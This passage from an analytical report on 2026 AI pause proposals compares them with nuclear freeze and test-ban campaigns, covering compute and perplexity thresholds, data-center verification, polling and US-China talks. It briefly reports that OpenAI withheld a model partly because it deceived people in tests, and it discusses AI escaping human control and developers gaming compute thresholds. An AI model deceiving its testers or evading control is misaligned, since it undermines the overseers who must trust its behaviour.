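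Supporters argued that a complete halt would be easier to check than a numerical limit. Satellites could already count missile silos and observe missile tests. If a country had promised to build no new missiles, a single new one would prove a violation, and nobody would have to know how many it already had.

Critics thought the nuclear freeze proposal was too simple to negotiate. Satellites could not see inside a warhead factory. Many fighter aircraft could carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs, and both the United States and the Soviet Union would want to replace weapons that wore out. In the House debate of 1983, opponents pressed the resolution's sponsors on which replacements a freeze would permit. Settling such questions could have taken years, and both sides would have kept building weapons in the meantime.

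The critics were right that a treaty would be hard to write, but that mattered less for a campaign. The freeze named two countries and a familiar class of weapons, and voters could understand it without knowing how negotiators would treat a fighter aircraft. AI campaigners have no such familiar class to name, so they have to describe which models they mean, and many of those do not exist yet.

### Four demands and one model

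The main AI demands are easier to compare when applied to the same model. Suppose a company wants to train a model with one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned) on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The total is about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, a sixth as much.

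| Demand | What would stop | For how long | Would it stop this model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Almost certainly |
| PauseAI's treaty | Training of the most advanced general models | Until developers can show they are safe | Yes |
| "Freeze AI Now" | AI development | Until the public and Congress set rules | Yes |
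| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | Development of advanced AI | Until a new federal department has rules in place | Probably |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, ban | Superintelligence | Permanently | Only if the model is capable enough |

The 2023 letter called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", a passage quoted in a U.S. Senate (2026) draft bill on data centers. If laboratories did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. But the letter set the limit by reference to a product, GPT-4, whose size and training computation OpenAI had not disclosed. Much smaller models now outperform GPT-4, so a ban on training anything more capable than it would today cover a large part of the industry.

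PauseAI tried to fix this by setting numerical thresholds. An early version of its proposal covered models with more than a trillion parameters, more than 10²⁵ training operations, or an expected score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The example model has exactly a trillion parameters, so it would fall just short of the first threshold, but its training used twelve times the second. The third is outdated because cheap models now exceed it.

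KQED described the October walkout's broader demand as a pause in AI development so that the public and Congress could set limits on how companies build and use the technology. Taken literally, that would stop the trillion-parameter model and many smaller ones. Some signs outside OpenAI's office were about elections and water, which suggests that the protesters were concerned about more than frontier training.

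Stop the AI Race's conditional pause would not take effect until every other major laboratory had made the same promise. The wording that Sloan admired requires the others to pause "credibly", so someone would have to judge whether they had. Before the March protest in San Francisco, SFist (2026) observed that the organizers had not said explicitly what they wanted a pause to accomplish.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt data center construction. This is the easiest demand to check because neighbors can see a building site. But a company that already had enough computers could train the example model without building another data center.

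### How the Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most developed American proposal. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

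The word "match" could let a court find that some existing products qualify, because models already equal skilled people at many kinds of mental work. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on September 23, the Associated Press described a narrower test, that a system must exceed human ability, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Depending on how much deception it takes to qualify, the ban might have covered GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld partly because it had deceived people in tests.

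The bill would pause other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and started reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing such a system and get approval before releasing it. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI. The example model would probably fall under the pause, but its developer could not tell by calculating the model's compute, because the sponsors' summary gives no compute threshold for advanced AI.

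The penalties make this uncertainty serious. A company that broke the ban could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But while someone who builds a bomb knows what it is, AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, when they might already have committed the crime. Reviewing plans before training would help, though reviewers would also have to predict the model's abilities.

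### Getting around a compute threshold

A compute threshold, a legal limit set by the amount of calculation used to train a model, avoids this problem because a developer can work out the figure in advance. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which companies must publish safety plans, not which must pause. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), as summarized by Legisletter, also defines advanced AI by its training. It would require federal testing and fine companies that fail to comply at least $1 million a day.

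The example model exceeds California's figure by 20 percent. If a pause used that figure as its limit, the company could cut the training text from 20 trillion tokens to 16 trillion. The total would fall to 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit, and the model would be only slightly weaker.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger loophole in the limit. It comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A threshold that counted only pretraining would therefore treat two very different models as nearly the same.

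Lawmakers can also count the later stages of training, as California does. But Epoch AI, a research group, points out that the same amount of computation adds different amounts of capability in different kinds of training. A billion operations of reinforcement learning may add far more or far less than a billion of pretraining. A company can also improve a finished model's results without more training by letting it reason for longer before it answers.

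More efficient methods weaken any fixed threshold over time. If researchers cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a rate in line with published estimates for language models, a company could match the example model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and about 1.3 × 10²⁵ after two. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each time it would apply to more companies and university laboratories.

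Industry practice also changes too quickly for a single number to capture. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how laboratories stopped making pretraining runs much larger and shifted to reinforcement learning, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5. By late 2026 pretraining was advancing quickly again, according to figures OpenAI released in November.

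### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

OpenAI released those figures to promote a different kind of limit, one on how well a model predicts text, as measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss.

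On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements and suggested that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set common safety standards. He acknowledged that this would help competitors see where OpenAI stood (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits and wait to cross each one until they reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

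Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, adopted the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, saw this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive, because a limit that rises only after an independent judge approves the safeguards could hold for years. The complaint would be fair if each company judged its own safeguards.

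Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in limiting loss. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. A limit would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to look for better training methods.

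Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies could manipulate perplexity. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it seem less capable than it is. The three still think a limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development. Pachocki had already named several difficulties, including that laboratories are hard to compare and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

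Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit by comparing open-weight reasoning models built on base models with the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a margin of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov doubts anyone can assume, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It would not pause AI, though it might satisfy people who want AI to slow down.

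Perplexity also lacks the main advantage of a test ban. American seismologists could record a Soviet explosion without Moscow's permission, but to check the perplexity of a company's unreleased model, outsiders would need access to the model and an agreed set of texts to test it on.

### What inspectors could see in a data center

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. Many AI companies have used Nvidia's H100 chip since 2023. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, about 100,000 H100s would take five weeks to train the example model, while 1,000 would take over nine years. With their cooling and other equipment, the 100,000 chips would draw roughly 150 megawatts, at least as much as 100,000 American homes.

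Governments could find most sites of that size from satellite images and electricity records. They could also trace chips from the factory, since few companies design and make them. A register of who owned each large batch would show where a secret training run was possible.

But finding a data center does not reveal what its computers are doing. The same building can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Inspectors inside could learn more, because pretraining a large model usually ties thousands of chips together in constant communication, while a small group of chips can answer a customer. Some researchers have proposed chips that occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on, which inspectors could compare with the owner's account.

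Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize because most of its computation can go to generating answers for a program to grade, which looks much like serving customers. A run using a tenth of the example's computation would need 10,000 H100s for five weeks. That is a tenth of the chips in a 100,000-chip data center, and the company could spread the work over several sites. Hardware inspections would not detect a researcher devising a better training method, or someone improving an open-weight model already copied onto private computers.

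Negotiators could exempt whatever they cannot check, as the 1963 test ban did with underground tests. A treaty might ban very large pretraining runs but allow reinforcement learning. The 1963 treaty still helped parents who were worried about fallout in milk, because the fallout mostly stopped even though testing continued. But an exemption for reinforcement learning would let models become more capable, which is the danger pause campaigners want to prevent.

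Such an exemption need not be permanent. Seismology improved, and in 1996 governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests of every size. In 2006 stations around the world recorded North Korea's first test, although it was smaller than a kiloton. Methods for inspecting computers may improve too. But the 1996 treaty came 33 years after the first test ban and has still not entered into force, and many AI campaigners do not think they have that long.

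### Why voters prefer guardrails to a ban

Support for banning more powerful AI depends heavily on the alternative. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a ban that would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than existing systems, until research showed that stronger systems would be safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21 (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

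The description of the ban was essentially the same in both questions, so support fell by two-thirds because a milder policy was available. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the first result as more a rejection of having no rules than a call for prohibition. Similarly, support for a local ban on data centers was 57 percent when the alternative was a data center with no AI rules, and 38 percent when the data center's AI systems would have safeguards.

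However, the wording favored the standards, which would require companies to build in guardrails that stop people from making bioweapons with AI and stop the AI itself from escaping human control. Anyone who believed such guardrails would work had little reason to want a ban. Pause campaigners doubt that companies know how to build them, but the question did not mention this doubt. The survey also took place three months before September's alarm, among people who had signed up to answer online polls.

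Another answer shows more sympathy for a pause than the 21 percent suggests. About 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which is close to the Future of Life Institute's demand of October 2025. People can easily agree with a statement when they are offered no alternative, but many evidently accept the principle and dislike the word "ban". Campaigners may do better to demand proof of control first and present a halt as the consequence if nobody can provide it.

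### A pause as a way to get something milder

The freeze never became a treaty, but it put pressure on Reagan to offer something else. Knopf's account of the freeze suggests that a demand can work this way even if it would be difficult to negotiate. The answers on AI point to similar pressure. If most voters would prefer a ban to no rules, politicians who block every rule are on the unpopular side. The same answers suggest that the pressure would ease once those politicians offered standards, well before anyone stopped a training run.

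Not all campaigners would regard that as a failure. Irreplaceable's freeze is meant to give Congress time to write rules, so strong rules without a freeze might satisfy many of its supporters. PauseAI's members would have less reason to be satisfied if they are right that the most advanced models cannot yet be made safe. Sanders and Casar have left themselves room to bargain, since they could give up the temporary pause and keep the new department, or keep the ban on superintelligence and let other development continue.

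The milder outcome was also easier to check in the 1980s than it would be for AI. The 1987 missile treaty let each side's inspectors count the other's missiles and watch them being destroyed. Safety standards for AI would require evidence that a model will not escape human control, and tests can reveal misbehavior but cannot prove that a model will never misbehave. Voters prefer the standards by three to one, even though inspectors could more easily confirm that a company had not started a very large pretraining run.

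## Is competition with China a stronger obstacle than the Soviet threat was?

Competition with China is the stronger obstacle in Washington, though probably not among American voters. American presidents distrusted Moscow but shared its fear of nuclear war, and Soviet leaders more than once stopped testing nuclear weapons before the United States did. President Trump has called fears of an AI catastrophe a hoax, and China has not offered to stop training more powerful models. But when a pollster asked Americans to choose between caution and staying ahead of countries like China, most chose caution.

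### Why Moscow's word was not enough

Opponents of the test ban and the freeze argued that if one side stopped and the other cheated, the cheater might gain an advantage that was hard to reverse. They also argued that cheating would be harder for an open society, whose legislators and newspapers might notice, than for a dictatorship, which could prepare in secret.

The collapse of the first test moratorium strengthened the case against a test ban. In 1961 Soviet scientists prepared new tests while diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva, then exploded more than 50 bombs in about ten weeks, including the largest ever. Kennedy said the following March that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. In August 1963 Edward Teller told the Senate that the test ban treaty would hold back American missile defenses.

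The worst Soviet cheating was on the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. After joining it, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest germ warfare program in history. Western governments did not grasp the program's size until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The work took place in laboratories that could pass for civilian ones, so it resembles AI training more closely than a nuclear explosion does. The program is a real precedent for the concern that a rival would cheat on an AI pause.

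### Did Moscow run the protests?

Critics also accused protesters of helping the enemy, knowingly or not. In May 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd, a Democrat, asked an organizer of a large SANE rally in New York about any Communist ties, and the organizer refused to answer. SANE's leaders responded by excluding Communists, and as a result the group lost many of its New York members and the support of Linus Pauling.

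Women Strike for Peace responded defiantly when the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned some of its members in December 1962. Supporters filled the hearing room with babies and bouquets. Dagmar Wilson, the group's founder, said she did not intend to keep Communists out. Newspapers mocked the committee, and the group came out of the hearings stronger.

Reagan revived the charge against the nuclear freeze movement. In October 1982 he said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of peace, and in November he spoke of foreign agents. The House Intelligence Committee had already questioned the CIA and FBI. When the committee published their testimony that December, its Democratic chairman, Edward Boland, said the testimony contained no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the movement. An FBI report declassified in March 1983 concluded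 that Moscow had tried to influence the movement but did not control it.

The Soviet bloc did try to influence the peace movement. Moscow financed the World Peace Council, an international body that reliably took its side, and East Germany's secret police covertly subsidized Generals for Peace, a group of retired NATO officers. But Soviet money does not explain why Vermont town meetings voted for a proposal that would also have stopped Soviet missile production.

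In September 2026 Trump blamed the warnings about AI on "negative forces" that he did not identify, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Reagan's charge was specific enough for investigators to check, but Trump's is too vague. The warnings are also hard to portray as a foreign plot because the heads of leading American AI companies have made some of them.

### Which answers worked, and with whom?

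The freeze campaign answered concerns about the Soviet threat mainly by asking both superpowers to freeze their nuclear arsenals. The historian E. P. Thompson helped found European Nuclear Disarmament, which opposed missiles on both sides and supported independent peace activists in the Soviet bloc. Soviet officials denounced the group, which made it harder to accuse Thompson of serving Soviet interests.

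The call for both sides to stop persuaded voters and many members of Congress, but not Reagan, who thought the Soviet Union was ahead. In a 1982 New York Times/CBS News poll, most people supported a freeze, but most opposed one if either side could cheat without being caught.

Verification addressed that worry, because a government with its own planes and seismometers did not have to trust Moscow. Verification mattered most in the Senate. Supporters of the 1963 treaty won over the military partly by promising that the arms race would continue. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty on condition that the United States keep testing underground, maintain strong weapons laboratories, improve its detection methods and stay ready to resume tests in the open air. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

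Contacts between experts had more effect in Moscow. From 1957, Western and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences. In 1980 the American cardiologist Bernard Lown and his Soviet colleague Evgeni Chazov, who treated the Soviet leadership, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Lown and Chazov warned that "when racing toward a precipice, it is progress to stop", a line quoted in Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*.

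Gorbachev listened to such people. In 1986 Soviet scientists let the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, place seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet governments had resisted inspectors for decades, so granting this access weakened the claim that Moscow would never allow outsiders to check.

Soviet testing halts gave campaigners their most concrete evidence that restraint could be mutual. The halt of March 1958 put pressure on Eisenhower to offer one too. Gorbachev began another on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and maintained it for a year and a half while the United States continued testing. Reagan's administration dismissed it as propaganda, but the House of Representatives took it more seriously and voted in 1986 to cut off money for all but the smallest tests. The House dropped the measure before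 Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. The Soviet Union announced a further halt in 1991, and in 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month halt on American tests, which President Bill Clinton later extended.

These answers were most persuasive to people who already had doubts about the arms race or had to face voters. They rarely changed the minds of officials who believed the other side was winning.

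### "Whoever wins AI wins"

On September 13, 2026, a day after Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said that winning would help deal with the technology's risks.

After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, Trump said the United States would not slow down on AI and should not cooperate with China on it. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). By early November he was more flexible, telling reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later he was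 again warning against robust regulation (*Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, Business Standard, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued more specifically that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using to break into computers (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). On this view, if American laboratories paused, the United States would lose its protection against attacks that are already happening.

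The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* adds that agreements don't work. Five countries had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and four more have acquired them since. The article argues that American promises to defend allies did more than the treaty to limit the spread. It also says a pause would come too late, because hackers have already used freely downloadable models against Taiwanese government websites.

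The hacking argument is the better of the two. A country under attack needs good defensive tools, and hackers will keep the models they have already downloaded. But a pause on training would leave existing defensive models in use and stop participating countries from building the next generation of models for attacks. The treaty's record is better than the article suggests. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. AI campaigners still have a problem, since an AI treaty without China would not bind the country Americans worry about most.

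### Would anyone win a race to lose control?

Campaigners reply that a country gains nothing by building superintelligence first if it cannot control it. Common Dreams illustrates this with a story from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 physicists considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking that if the danger was real, it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity.

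Compton's reasoning can be used to work out how high the risk of extinction must be to justify pausing despite a rival. Suppose a president thinks human extinction would be ten times as bad as China building superintelligence first, and that a pause would raise the chance of China doing so by 30 percentage points. Racing would then make sense only if it added less than 3 points to the chance of extinction. If the president thought extinction would be a thousand times as bad, the threshold would be 0.03 points.

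The Manhattan Project physicists could calculate the risk that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they became confident that it would not. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence. A president who thinks the risk is close to zero has little reason to stop AI development, however terrible extinction would be. The disagreement with Trump is therefore mostly about whether the danger is real, and only secondarily about China.

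The same project shows that a country can keep racing against a rival that has dropped out. Its scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany had largely given up on building one by the time the American effort was fully under way. The comparison with China is limited, because Chinese companies release strong new models publicly and few people doubt that they are competing.

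Another reply is that the American lead allows time for a pause. American companies could perhaps pause for longer than their present lead without falling behind, because some Chinese progress comes from studying American models and methods, and American export controls limit China's supply of chips. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the systems around them.

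Trump cites the same lead as a reason to keep going. That is consistent if he values the lead itself, but it makes speed less urgent, because a country that is ahead "by a lot" has more room for caution than one that is barely ahead.

### What has China actually done?

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, mostly to protect political control. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government. Rules that took effect in September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content. A government-backed safety framework published the same month covers the danger of losing control of AI. The Communist Party has an interest in avoiding systems it cannot control, so campaigners are right that China has its own reasons for restraint.

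China's proposals to other countries focus more on cooperation and access than on limiting AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. Neither the proposed organization nor the plan would stop a Chinese laboratory from training a more powerful model.

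On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover restricted models deployed overseas but still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls might slow the spread of some dangerous systems, but they also treat advanced AI as a national asset to protect, as American chip controls do.

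China's support for open-weight models is a particular problem for a pause. Releasing these models gives countries that distrust American companies an alternative, but no later treaty could take back the abilities it makes available.

### A hotline without a test ban

American and Chinese officials did talk about AI in 2026. On September 20, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, leaving chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Before the Washington summit a few days later, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

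The summit produced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government's account, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), referred to "AI", as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

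Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

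Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. According to Bessent, the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

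The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages traveled. Negotiators agreed on the test ban the following month. Both agreements came from the fear the crisis had caused, and the hotline did not itself lead to the treaty. Trump and Xi have begun with the channel, but they have not been through a comparable crisis.

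### The companies ask the United Nations for rules

On September 23, 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards on AI. Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, work out how to verify what models can do, and set common testing standards. Neither asked for a pause. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models since calling for a slower pace less than two weeks earlier.

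Several European governments were sympathetic. France had convened the meeting, and its foreign minister compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to put control of AI at the center of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, did not join the calls for pacing and coordination. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or create new global bodies to constrain it. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects" global regulation. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques and a "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models. Aguirre (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed the calls but said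 the urgency required practical solutions.

Altman also told the council that OpenAI was not locked in a race that would force it to act rashly. If that is true, competition with China is a weaker excuse for American companies than they often suggest.

### Rough parity and a disputed finish line

By the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal nuclear forces, and each could destroy the other even after being attacked first. A few hundred extra warheads would not have changed that, so a freeze would have left neither side exposed. Both governments also knew that the danger they were trying to avoid was nuclear war.

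The United States and the Soviet Union did not need nuclear parity to agree on a test ban in 1963. The United States had far more warheads, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the ban would help preserve American technological superiority. Khrushchev accepted the treaty anyway, because his smaller arsenal was enough to deter an attack.

It is less clear how much AI would be "enough". If superintelligence could rapidly improve itself, a lead of a few months might become permanent, and stopping in second place would be dangerous. If AI's benefits come mainly from using it well across the economy, no country wins the race outright and a few months matter little. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because the technology has so many civilian uses. In one model she describes, closely matched competitors are particularly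 dangerous, and spending on safety can add to the risk by encouraging companies to release immature systems sooner.

An American lead also makes agreement harder, because terms that reassure Washington are likely to worry Beijing. A pause that kept the United States ahead while chip controls stayed in place could look to China as the Baruch Plan looked to Stalin. Hatz cites an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. By that argument, an AI agreement has to wait until both governments fear the technology more than they fear each other. Washington could offer China more chips in return for limits that the United States could inspect, but it has kept chip controls out of the talks.

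In some ways China is an easier rival to deal with than the Soviet Union was. It trades heavily with the United States, and its leader met the American president three times in 2026. American controls on chips can slow Chinese AI development during a pause, whereas by the 1960s the Soviet Union could build bombs without American parts. But campaigners still lack an offer from China that would make an American refusal look unreasonable, as the Soviet halts in nuclear testing did in 1958 and 1985.

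### Voters choose caution over speed

In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten favored developing AI carefully to manage potential risks to the country, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). Men, Republicans, conservatives and people 65 and older were more likely than others to prefer rapid progress, but majorities in every group chose caution. The margin of error was three points, far too small to affect the result.

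The poll shows that mentioning China does not by itself turn most voters against caution, which weakens any claim that the public demands a race. It does not show that voters would accept a pause, because "careful" development is still development, and even Trump says he will be careful. Respondents also were not told to assume that caution would let China take the lead, so many who chose caution may have thought the United States could be careful and stay ahead.

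A Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group focused on technological competition, suggests that many Americans want both safety rules and a lead in AI. In spring 2025, about four in five wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. A similar share thought it at least somewhat important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

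A better test would be to ask whether American companies should stop if China does not, and then whether they should stop if China agrees to inspections. The freeze polls suggest that the answers would differ widely, and that campaigners should include both countries in their demand, as Forsberg did. PauseAI's proposed treaty would cover both countries, but a bill in Congress can bind only the American side.

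## Do dissenting AI researchers carry the weight that the atomic scientists did?

AI researchers who warn about their own field have drawn more public attention to the danger than any march has, but they have less authority than the atomic scientists had after Hiroshima. They are more like those scientists before Hiroshima, who warned officials about a weapon nobody had used and changed almost nothing.

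### What the physicists won and lost

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote a report for the secretary of war. They predicted that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would start an arms race, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. Four higher-ranking physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In July Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group, collected 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published surrender terms. The petition went through Army channels, and Truman probably did not see it before the bombing.

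After Hiroshima, politicians and reporters wanted to hear from physicists. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the Federation of American Scientists and started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that explained the new weapon to the public. Meyer quotes Albert Einstein, who argued in 1946 that scientists had to carry the facts of atomic energy to "the village square" because politicians' decisions ultimately depended on the public.

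The atomic scientists' first big fight was over who would control atomic research. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers run a new atomic commission, with prison terms for scientists who broke its secrecy rules. Oppenheimer supported the bill at first, but younger scientists went to Washington to lobby against it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put civilians in charge, although it kept strict secrecy and gave the military a formal voice. The act was the scientists' clearest legislative success, but it did not limit the number of bombs, and the civilian commission later ran the hydrogen bomb tests.

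The scientists' new authority did not extend to unbuilt weapons. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet nuclear test, the commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller and others argued for it, and in January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. This is the closest nuclear parallel to AI dissent. Leading experts with inside knowledge opposed a more powerful technology before anyone had built it, and lost largely because a rival might build it first.

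### Pauling against Teller

Scientists were more effective against nuclear testing, which was already spreading fallout. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for an international agreement to stop the tests. More than 9,000 scientists had signed it, and the total later passed 11,000. Many were biologists or chemists who had never worked on a weapon, but had training relevant to how fallout might affect the body.

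Teller led the experts on the other side. In 1957 he and the physicist Ernest Lawrence told President Eisenhower that further tests could produce bombs with very little fallout. In February 1958 Teller debated Pauling on television. In a book published that year, Teller and Albert Latter compared the danger of worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight.

Teller and Pauling disagreed partly about how to describe a small risk. Suppose fallout gave each person a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer. Few people would worry about that for themselves, but across the 2.9 billion people then alive it would mean 29,000 deaths. Teller emphasized the risk to each person, while Pauling emphasized the total number of deaths. They also disagreed about whether very small doses did any harm, which nobody could then settle.

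This disagreement did not prevent a treaty. Both sides accepted that fallout was in the milk, so parents who heard the debate learned that the exposure was real and might be dangerous. In 1963 the Senate approved the test ban even though Teller testified against it. By then President Kennedy's science advisers supported the treaty, so senators could vote for it with expert backing.

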